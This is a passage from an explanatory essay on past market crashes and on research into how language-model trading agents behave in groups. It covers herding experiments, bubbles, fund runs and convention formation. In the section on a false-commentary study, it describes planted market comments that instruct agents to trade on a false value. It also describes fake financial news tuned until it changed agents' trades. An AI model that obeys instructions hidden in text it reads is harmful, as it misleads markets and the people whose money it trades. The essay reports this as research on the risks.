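Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, place more weight on the way US trading is split among many venues. Their evidence suggests that the arbitrage connecting these venues broke down before the crash, so a seller in one venue could reach only the buyers there. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen summarises the work and adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between venues were also the first to crash. When the price gap was widest, traders could buy the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than buyers were offering for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. The large seller kept selling the cheaper E-mini, which cost it an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million.

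The recovery also has more than one possible explanation. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of some SPY trades began to run late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began labelling these trades as late, and prices started to rise immediately afterwards. Their preliminary suggestion is that traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices, then returned once the labels showed which ones were old. The five-second pause had come only moments earlier, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

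The large sale in a thin market is the best-supported trigger, but it doesn't fully explain the crash. The sale would probably have done much less damage if it had been spread over five hours instead of twenty minutes, or if buyers' software had not stopped at the same time. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, because programs written by different firms for different purposes affected one another through prices and volume.

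### The same rule: October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many pension funds and other large investors were then using portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by selling as the market falls and buying as it rises.

In a simple version, an investor with a $100 million fund sets a minimum value of $80 million and always holds shares worth three times the amount above that minimum. At the start, that means $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If shares fall 10 per cent, the holding shrinks to $54 million and the fund to $94 million. The fund is now only $14 million above its minimum, so the investor can hold only $42 million in shares and must sell $12 million, or 22 per cent of the holding.

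This works well for one investor as long as someone else is willing to buy, but when many investors follow the rule, it produces the feedback loop described earlier. The Brady Commission, which investigated the crash for the US president, estimated that portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. After prices fell in the week before the crash, the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales by the close on Friday 16 October, but portfolio insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders knew that more selling was coming and had reason to sell first. On the Monday, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, which was over 40 per cent of futures volume, excluding trades that floor traders made for themselves.

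Much of this was only partly automated. Computers calculated how much to sell, but people decided whether to follow the calculation and passed orders to traders on the exchange floor. The rule also cannot fully explain the fall in share prices, because prices fell sharply that month even in countries where few investors used it.

*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) compares price falls in past crashes with a theory that predicts how far a sale should move the price, given its size and the market's normal volume and volatility. The fall on 19 October 1987 was about as large as the theory predicts for the amount that portfolio insurers sold. The temporary fall was larger than predicted in the 2010 Flash Crash and again three days after the 1987 crash, when heavy selling at the opening drove the futures price down 20 per cent. In 1929, when selling was slower, prices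 fell less than predicted. Kyle and Obizhaeva infer that fast selling makes temporary falls worse. They compare only five crashes, and markets changed in many other ways between 1929 and 2010, but the pattern fits what investigators found about the selling program in 2010.

### The same positions: August 2007

Investors can also be forced into the same trades without sharing a rule for when to sell. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models suffered their largest losses yet. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet equal amounts against shares rated as expensive, so a fall in the whole market should have had little effect on them.

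The quantitative funds' models relied on similar data and had picked many of the same shares. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. Such a fund sells the shares it owns, which pushes their prices down, and buys back the shares it had bet against, which pushes their prices up. Every fund with similar positions loses on both. Most had borrowed to enlarge their positions, so losses forced them to sell as well.

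Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' accounts, so they tested the idea by simulating a simple strategy of buying recent losers and betting against recent winners. A fund that bought $1 of shares and bet against another $1 for every $1 of its own money would have lost 6.85 per cent over 7, 8 and 9 August and gained 5.92 per cent on 10 August. A fund that had borrowed enough to hold $4 on each side would have lost about 27 per cent in those three days, if it had not been forced to close its positions first. The quick recovery suggests that the selling itself had moved prices and that the companies' prospects had not changed.

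In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to infer two waves of selling. A small one ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a larger one from the opening of trading on 6 August until 1:00 p.m. From 8 August, firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell also withdrew some of their money, which made each remaining sale more damaging.

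Software placed many of these trades, but managers and lenders probably made many of the decisions to reduce risk. The episode took days, but that was still too fast for most funds to work out what was happening, because none could see how much its holdings overlapped with its rivals'. The wider market gave little warning either. Sales of some shares and purchases of others largely cancel out in an index, so the index can stay almost unchanged during a violent shift among these funds.

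### A large move without clear news: October 2014

The market for US government bonds is one of the most heavily traded in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, prices there rose sharply and then fell back. The yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but nothing happened at 9:33 that would explain the size of the move.

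Five US authorities studied the episode for the U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). They had access to trading records that are not public, but their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2015). The records did show that principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and mostly by computer, sharply increased their activity and started many of the purchases as prices rose and many of the sales as they fell. According to the New York Fed's *Oct 15 Joint Staff Report Overview*, banks that deal in these bonds increased their trading by less and at times withdrew their offers to sell.

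The principal trading firms also supplied most of the orders waiting for others to accept. The trade association FIA notes from the same findings that these firms kept offering to buy and sell throughout, at prices that stayed close together. They reduced their risk by offering smaller amounts. FIA represents these firms and naturally prefers this reading, but smaller offers also help explain how the price could move so far without a gap opening between buyers and sellers. If each offer covers half the usual number of bonds, a buyer uses it up twice as fast and moves on to the next price.

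A similar pattern followed a false news report in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped within minutes and recovered once the agency denied the story. The common cause was easy to find in that case, but the authorities found none for the 2014 event, even though they had far better records.

### One faulty system: Knight Capital

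On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Technicians had installed new software on seven of its eight order-handling servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old, defective function. The new instructions activated that function. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of further orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC later found that Knight lacked adequate controls to prevent this.

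This episode was one firm's failure rather than a collective shift, though commentators often list it with the flash crashes because it was fast and caused by software. Other firms' programs responded to the unusual prices, and some profited by trading against Knight, but they did not all start to sell or withdraw as a result. Knight's owners suffered most of the damage. Turning off one server would have ended the episode, whereas in 2010 removing any single machine would not have brought the buyers back.

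### Forced sales in crypto: October 2025

The fall in cryptocurrency prices on 10 October 2025 is the clearest recent example of automation's role in such episodes. That afternoon, President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 earlier in the day to about $105,000, and many smaller currencies fell much further. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in forced closures of trading positions over 24 hours, across about 1.6 million traders' accounts. The true total may have been higher, because some exchanges publish only part of their data.

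These closures, called liquidations, follow from trading with borrowed money. A trader who deposits $1,000 can take a $10,000 position, and a 10 per cent fall then wipes out the deposit. The exchange's software closes the position shortly before that point so that the exchange doesn't take a loss. In older markets, a broker would often ask the customer for more money and wait hours or days for an answer. A crypto exchange usually closes the position at once, at any hour, and the sale lowers the price, which brings other traders' positions closer to liquidation.

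Some of the software also made matters worse. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral using its own price, so some customers lost positions because of a price that existed only there. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. Other exchanges ran short of buyers for the positions they were closing and forcibly closed some profitable positions to balance their books. Traders who held those positions to protect against losses elsewhere lost that protection in the middle of the fall.

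Automation caused the sell-off's speed and much of its depth, but did not start it. A political announcement gave both people and programs a reason to sell, and traders had chosen to borrow heavily. The liquidation software followed fixed rules that the exchanges had published in advance. The episode did not require artificial intelligence, and similar chains of liquidations had happened in crypto markets before language-model agents existed.

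### What fast traders do on ordinary days

These episodes are a small and unrepresentative sample of automated trading, which normally runs without incident. Researchers usually judge its everyday effect by the spread, the difference between the prices at which a person can buy and sell. If a share costs $10.02 to buy and sells for $10.00, the spread is two cents, and anyone who buys and immediately sells loses two cents a share.

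Programs tend to trade shares that already have small spreads, so a simple comparison would overstate how much they narrow spreads. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish price quotes automatically, which made trading by computer easier, and it introduced the change for different shares at different times. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) compares shares that had the new system with shares still waiting for it. Automated trading narrowed spreads for large companies' shares, but the study found no clear benefit for small ones. It covered a mostly calm period of rising prices, so the result does not show how the same programs behave in a crash.

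Fast traders can cause losses for slower firms as well as making trading cheaper. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the days before the Flash Crash, high-frequency firms made about 34 per cent of E-mini purchases that immediately accepted an existing offer, but about 58 per cent of those made just before the price rose. They were taking the last offers at the old price before slower traders could withdraw or accept them. Slower firms' offers therefore tend to be accepted when the sale is bad for them, so they may post fewer offers. Kirilenko and colleagues think that in calm markets this fast trading speeds up price changes slightly without driving prices in one direction. Under stress, it can add to a fall that has already begun.

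In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) found that when a single share moved sharply, high-frequency trading firms usually traded against the move, helping to absorb it. When several shares moved sharply at the same time, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied. A firm can carry a loss on one share if its other holdings are steady, but simultaneous losses use up the money it has available for all of them. The same firms can therefore steady a market through many small disturbances and still withdraw during a rare one that affects the whole market.

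## Do language-model traders make markets steadier or more fragile?

The trading programs in the crashes of 1987, 2010 and 2025 followed rules that people had written. A trader built on a language model usually has no written rule for a falling price. It takes in prices, news and instructions as text and produces an order, so the most direct way to learn how many such traders behave as a group is to observe them trading together. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulated markets. It suggests that language-model traders keep prices close to true values when their information is accurate, but push prices away from those values when they all read the same falsehood.

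### What firms and brokers allow

Large financial firms use agents widely but seldom let them trade. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK markets regulator. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's report on the survey, gives the main figures. Of the firms that responded, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but only 2 per cent gave them high autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades alone. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and they reported on themselves.

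Officials describe the same pattern. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told a parliamentary committee in April that financial firms' use of agentic AI did not yet threaten the whole system, but that the risk could rise rapidly. In June she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, as Seers reported. Nearly half of the capital markets firms in a survey described by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, regularly used generative AI. Human traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while, according to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. They have an interest in that forecast, but the surveys give it some support.

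Firms can still act alike when a person is in charge of each trade, if those people all consult the same systems. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79 per cent of the reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth.

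Private customers have gone further. The US broker Robinhood, which serves many amateur investors, opened its platform to customers' agents in May 2026. Robinhood (2026) announced that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents to trade in, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Its chief executive said in October that these accounts held over $250 million, according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

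These figures average roughly $1,700 per account and 200 tool uses per account a day. The tools provide market data as well as trading, so the number of uses does not show how many trades the agents made. Robinhood's customers held nearly $400 billion, of which about 0.06 per cent was in agents' accounts. Selling everything in those accounts at once would barely affect the market for a large company's shares, although it could move the market for a small company's.

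Robinhood's safeguards protect the individual customer. An agent can spend only the money in its own account, and customers must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Neither safeguard prevents many agents from making the same trade. In September, Robinhood announced a newer version that lets customers build an agent inside the app from a short list of models, one of them free until the end of the year. Customers can also subscribe to the same outside data services, including one that flags shares attracting attention on social media. Robinhood plans to let agents repeat a standing instruction around the clock, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold. If thousands of customers choose the same model, feed and hour, they will recreate most of the common causes described earlier.

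Crypto markets may adopt trading agents even faster. The head of the data company Nansen said that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. Jonathan Hall, a committee member, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These warnings concern what agents might do once they trade on a larger scale.

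### Less herding than professionals

Herding can be sensible for each person who does it. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth a lot or nothing, and traders decide one after another whether to buy. Each has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two traders buy, which suggests that both had favourable hints. The third trader's hint is unfavourable and cancels out one of the earlier hints, but the other still leaves a 70 per cent chance that the share is valuable. If the price has not risen, the third trader should buy too, and so should every later trader.

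Economists call this an information cascade. From the third trader onwards, nobody's private hint affects what they do, so their trades reveal nothing new about the share's value. If the share is worthless, there is a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two hints were both wrong and everyone in the queue buys it. In most markets each purchase raises the price, which weakens the reason to copy earlier buyers.

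In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tested whether language models herd in this way. They repeated an experiment, published by Cipriani and Guarino in 2009, in which 32 financial professionals acted as traders. They gave four language models instructions that mirrored the originals and averaged the results. In both experiments, a decision counted as rational if the trader followed the private hint.

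| | Language models | Human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private hint | 61 to 97 per cent | 46 to 51 per cent |
| Decisions in a cascade | 0 to 9 per cent | About 20 per cent |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment. When the models ignored their hints, they traded against the market's recent direction, which would tend to dampen price movements. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer bubbles caused by people following the crowd.

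However, the models relied too much on their own hints and sometimes gave up profit by disregarding the information in other people's trades. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, the models followed the crowd when that was profitable, though still not readily. The professionals had received no such guidance. Hansen and Lee included it because a financial firm would probably adjust a model similarly before trading with it. The independence that steadied the experimental market is therefore partly a flaw, and firms have a strong incentive to correct it.

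In another variation, Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the hints, which had been neutral in the original experiment. The results hardly changed when green meant that the asset was probably valuable and red that it probably was not. When they swapped the two meanings, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained the colours. This might confuse human traders too, but different people would probably make different mistakes, whereas all copies of a model are likely to share such a weakness.

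Newer versions have since replaced the four Claude, Llama and Amazon Nova models used in the experiment. The experiment also gave each trader its own independent hint, so it could not show what happens when all the traders receive the same information.

### Smaller bubbles, mostly

In a second type of experiment, traders know how to calculate what an asset is worth, but human groups regularly bid its price far above that value. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran this experiment with language models. Each trader began with four shares and 100 units of cash and traded for 30 rounds. In every round, each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earned 5 per cent interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back each share for 14.

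The value of a share is also 14 throughout. The average dividend is 0.7, which is 5 per cent of 14, so at that price a share earns the same return as cash. At a price of 28 a share would yield only 2.5 per cent, and a buyer could do better than holding cash only by selling the share for more.

Henning and colleagues filled each market with twenty copies of one model and compared the results with nineteen markets of human traders. They reported the average squared distance between the price and 14. The table gives the square root of that figure, so that it is in the same units as the price.

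| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Kept rising without a crash |
| Human traders, average price | 20.7 | Large bubble |

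Every model kept the price much closer to 14 than people did. Yet Henning and colleagues classed only two of the six models as rational and judged three closest to the human pattern, though with smaller bubbles. They then put four copies of each model into the same market and ran it three times. The price stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a noticeable bubble in the third. Three runs are too few to show how often a mixed market would form a bubble.

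The language models also used less varied strategies than people did. This helps when the shared strategy is right. If twenty agents all calculate a value of 14, they will sell whenever the price goes above it, which keeps any bubble small. But the agents in this experiment could calculate the value with one division from the information they were given, and the design may have been in their training data, since economists have used it for decades. Nobody can calculate the value of a real company that way. If twenty similar agents overestimate a company's future profits, there will be no group with a different view to sell.

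Other simulated markets have been less stable. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on language-model traders, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a market with up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and produced self-fulfilling bubbles. In another, agents with similar prompts made correlated trades. Stability evidently depends on the market's rules and the information in the prompt as well as on the model.

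### The same agents with true and false information

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026) is the most useful of these studies because it varied the quality of the information while keeping the market's rules the same. Its first experiment, described earlier, involved no market. It gave the seven models 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions.

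More capable pairs of models made more similar choices once the effect of that gap was removed. This held whether capability was measured by people's votes between chatbots' answers or by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability and a shared supplier together accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation between pairs on the first measure and 58 per cent on the second.

The relationship is less certain than those figures suggest. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data, and ordinary significance tests do not account for this. The list of capability scores includes eight models, although the experiment reportedly used seven. One of the eight, GPT-5.4 nano, ranks near the top on the first measure and near the bottom on the second, so at least one measure is a poor guide to its ability. Most of the others were also small,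 cheap models. However, Kim and colleagues found a similar relationship between accuracy and shared errors among far more models, which makes this finding more credible.

The second experiment in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* simulated trading in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 at round 33 and fell to 90 at round 66. Some traders bought and sold at random. The rest were copies of a single language model. Each copy received the current and recent prices, its own holdings and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the average net order.

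With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced random traders. The models differed mainly in how much they traded when the price was wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ordered about 1.51 units for every unit of difference between price and value, and the average pricing error was 1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered 1.15 units, and the error was 2.10. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell between them on both measures. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests, but prices were least accurate with it because it placed smaller orders.

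A market can be accurate and still be volatile. Volatility rose with the share of language-model traders even when their information was sound. Some of this increase is harmless, because a price that reaches its new level in a few rounds moves more sharply than one that adjusts slowly. But instability at the peaks also increased, so the result was mixed even in favourable conditions.

In the third experiment, every agent also received eight market comments in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the agents still kept the price more accurate than random traders did. In the other, all eight comments said the estimate of fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. The price then strayed further from the true value as the share of language-model traders rose. When every trader was a language model, the average error was five to seven times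 as large as in a market of random traders.

When agents all trade on the difference between the price and their estimate of value, they can move the price towards the true value or away from it. Suppose the price is 100 and the true value has just risen to 120. If the agents all have a sound estimate of 120, they buy, and the price rises towards 120. If they all accept the commentary, they cut that estimate by 25 to 30 per cent, to between 84 and 90, and sell, so the price moves away from 120.

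The harm comes from errors the agents share, which averaging cannot remove. When their estimates are accurate, they share little error. Their actions are highly correlated whether or not the estimates are accurate, so correlation between actions cannot be the cause of the harm.

Hansen and Lee's results do not conflict with these. In both studies, the models relied heavily on the information in their prompts. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a different hint, so the agents' mistakes were independent and largely cancelled out. In the other study, the commentary led all the agents to make the same mistake. Acting on supplied information can therefore protect a market from cascades but also expose it to a false report.

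### How far the false-commentary result can be trusted

The size of the effect depends heavily on the researchers' choices. If agents fully accepted the false commentary, the price would settle 25 to 30 per cent below the true value, and a milder falsehood would have produced a smaller error. Once the price had settled around the false value, agents would buy about as often as they sold, and only the purchases would move the price towards the true value, so about half of all orders would do so. The agents' orders fit this account. With the false commentary, 54 per cent of Haiku's orders and 68 per cent of Gemini's moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100 per cent with generic commentary. For Sonnet, the figure with the false commentary was 42 per cent.

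The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment therefore tested both whether the models followed instructions hidden in the text they read and whether they could judge conflicting evidence. Following hidden instructions is a security problem that developers can try to fix. None of the commentary supported the true estimate. In a real market, some analysts would normally disagree, and an agent could check company accounts or other prices.

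The comparison with random traders is also severe because random traders read nothing, so false information cannot mislead them. Human traders do read the news, and in 2013 a false report from the hacked Associated Press account moved a market with many people in it. The experiment had no human group, so it cannot show whether language models are more easily misled than the traders they would replace.

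Each simulated market contained copies of one model, and each false-commentary condition had only three runs. A mixture of models might have behaved differently, though perhaps only slightly, because all of them would have read the same commentary. The market also lacked two things that made past crashes worse. Buyers could not disappear as they did in 2010, because the dealer always offered to buy and sell at a fixed spread, and no trader had borrowed money that a lender could demand back. Wang and Saxena's crash simulations, discussed earlier, come closer to those conditions.

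The title's claim about better models goes beyond the experiments. The evidence linking capability to correlation comes from the scenarios, while the evidence that false information does damage comes from the simulated market. No experiment compared markets of more and less capable agents and traced a difference in stability to correlation among the agents. The simulated market included only three models, too few to settle the question.

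This susceptibility is probably real. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating a report contained, even a fake one. In another, researchers wrote fake financial news and refined it according to the agents' reactions. About 69 per cent of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7 per cent changed the trade. These attacks target one agent at a time and succeed less often than showing an agent eight unanimous comments in every round. But a success rate of about one in four would matter if thousands of agents read the same item.

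### Whether to leave a fund

Investors can also make a market fragile by pulling out their money. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies investors in a mutual fund, which pools people's money and lets them redeem their shares for cash. When investors leave, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, and those who stay bear the cost.

Their simulated fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom choose whether to redeem or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25. The payoff from staying depends on the strength of the fund's investments, θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and on the number of other investors who leave, W:

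payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others redeem, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. The better choice therefore depends on what an investor expects the others to do, as in Danielsson and Uthemann's model. Regardless of what the others do, an investor should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77.

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of artificial investor. The first used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method introduced earlier. It started with no information about the payoffs and kept a running estimate of what each choice earned. After each of 500,000 training rounds, it moved the estimate for its latest choice a tenth of the way towards the payoff it had received. The second was DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It received the payoff formula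 in its prompt and made one decision, with no practice.

Both kinds of investor made the right choice when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong. In between, the Q-learning investors all switched at θ = 0.56, the point where an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if each of the others tossed a coin. The language-model investors split, with some redeeming and others staying at the same value of θ.

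They disagreed even though all 30 were copies of one model, with identical prompts and the setting meant to minimise randomness. Anand and colleagues analysed the model's written reasoning. The copies correctly calculated how many departures would make staying unprofitable, but they made different assumptions about how many there would be. Some assumed that everyone would settle on the best joint outcome, and stayed. Others assumed that the rest would play safe, or that each was equally likely to stay or leave, and redeemed. The question had no single right answer, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the reasoning.

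This qualifies the earlier evidence that copies of a model behave alike. They do so when the prompt points towards one answer, right or wrong, but can choose differently when the evidence is balanced. In the fund, these differences made a complete run less likely at some values of θ but also made the outcome hard to predict.

### Why learning from experience made investors leave

The two kinds of investor differed most when Anand and colleagues added the risk of default. Before, investors who stayed earned a return proportional to θ. Now θ was the probability that the fund paid them the full return, and if it didn't, they got nothing. The average payoff was the same, so an investor who cared only about averages should have made the same choices.

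The language-model investors multiplied the payoff by its probability, and their redemptions barely changed. The Q-learning investors redeemed far more often, even at values of θ where staying was better regardless of what other investors did.

The cause is how they learned. Take θ = 0.8 and suppose that everyone stays, so that staying earns 1.6 on average. A default pays nothing and cuts an investor's estimate by a tenth. After five defaults in a row, an estimate of 1.6 falls to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming, so the investor switches to redeeming. Five in a row happen only once in about 3,000 attempts, but training lasts hundreds of thousands of rounds. After switching, the investor learns about staying only in the occasional rounds when it chooses at random. Those become rarer as training goes on, so a mistake late in training may never be corrected. Each departure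 also lowers the payoff for those who remain, which pushes them towards leaving.

Researchers call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even when it was cold. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but on an outcome that was bad for all of them.

The final variation gave each investor a private and slightly inaccurate reading of θ. The language-model investors became consistent. In their written reasoning, they assumed that others would redeem on readings below a certain threshold, and the overall pattern of redemptions closely matched the theory. Danielsson and Uthemann used the same type of global game, so the result gives some support to their assumption that AI investors would reason this way. The Q-learning investors redeemed more than the theory predicts when the readings were imprecise, but they did not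 all leave together because their readings differed.

An agent's design therefore affects what can go wrong. An agent that learns from its own results can become too cautious after a run of bad luck, and many agents trained in the same environment can learn the same bias. An agent that reasons from a description avoids this bias, but it relies on the description being correct and on its assumptions about others. A supervisor who knew only that a fund's investors used AI could not tell which of these problems to expect.

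The language model had considerable help in this experiment. Its prompt contained an exact formula for the payoffs, and some of its reasoning identified the problem as a global game, a standard topic in economics textbooks. Anand and colleagues got similar results after removing the financial context from the prompt, and they argue that a memorised solution would not be expected to produce the varied answers seen in the first experiment. Real investors in a troubled fund know neither the formula nor the true costs of selling its assets. The study also used only one language model and the simplest form of Q-learning, so it shows that design can matter but not how any particular commercial system would behave.

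### What nobody has yet measured

Language models already trade real money in public contests. Ren and colleagues describe one in which six leading models traded crypto derivatives and most lost money over a short season. Such contests show whether a model trades well, but they involve too few agents and too little money to show how a large number of them would affect prices.

Ren and colleagues found few studies of agents trading together in a live market, and none that applied the usual measures of herding. One such measure compares the share of traders buying a stock with the share buying across all stocks, to test whether traders crowd into the same stocks more than chance would explain. A broker with 150,000 agent accounts has the records to test for this, at least among its own customers.

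The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, will test language-model agents in a simulated market. In *Project Logos*, the agents will act as portfolio managers and be compared with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to study how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated.

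The comparison with rule-based managers should be more informative than one with random traders, because many funds already use rules. Following agents over time would also show whether risk limits force them to sell together, which one-off decisions cannot reveal. In her April letter, Breeden described similar joint work on herding, which could also explore whether agents whose objectives take account of public policy would reduce the danger. The project was still under way when BIS last updated its description in June 2026, and no results were included.

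## How can a population of language models flip from one shared choice to another?

Traders in a market affect one another mainly through the price, but agents can also respond directly to one another's choices. A group that does so may settle on one option, keep to it for a long time and then switch to another. Researchers study this with simple tasks, such as picking a letter, in which no option is better than another, so any agreement must come from the agents' influence on one another or from quirks of the model.

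### Agreement without a leader

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because others do, such as driving on the left. Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions arise. In this game, random pairs of players try to use the same name for something. In the standard version, described by Baronchelli (2017) in *The Emergence of Consensus*, each player keeps a list of names. In each pair, the speaker picks a name from its list. If the listener also has that name, both players delete all their other names; otherwise, the listener adds it to its list.

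Suppose a player who knows only name A meets one who knows both A and B. If the first player speaks, both end up with A alone. If the second speaks, it picks A half the time, with the same result, and otherwise picks B, which the first player then adds to the names it knows. A therefore gains from three in four of these meetings. B gains just as often when a player who knows only B meets one who knows both. The name with more players who know only that name therefore has more chances to gain players who know both, and in a large population it takes over.

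In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a version of this game. Each group contained 24 copies of one model. In every interaction, two agents each chose one of ten letters, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five interactions but did not mention a group, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

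Every group nevertheless settled on one letter. Three of the four models did so by the fifteenth round, after about 30 interactions per agent (a round has as many interactions as there are agents). Groups of 200 also agreed, in a similar number of rounds.

### A preference that no single agent has

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good. In some cases the model already favoured certain letters on its first choice. To look for other causes, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

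The lean towards M came from how the model handled conflicting memories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 84.8 per cent of the time. Once M was slightly ahead, agents met it in more of their successful interactions and repeated it. A company that tested only the first choice of a single copy of the model would not have detected this bias.

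Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can also strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference. Single Llama agents favoured the word "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

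### Overturning a convention

Once all the agents use the same letter, every interaction succeeds and no agent has a reason to change. Flint Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. Each time an ordinary agent met one of them, it lost points and the new letter entered its memory. Every agent adopted the new letter if the minority was larger than a critical size; otherwise the group stayed mixed.

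*Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts the tipping point in the rule-based naming game at about 10 per cent of the population. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which the tipping point for people was about 25 per cent. The 194 participants, in ten groups, first agreed on a name for a face, and then bots making up 15 to 35 per cent of each group pushed a different name.

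For language models, the tipping point ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent (16 agents in a group of 24, a majority). Dislodging a letter that the model's groups tended to favour took more committed agents. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

### Conformity against bias

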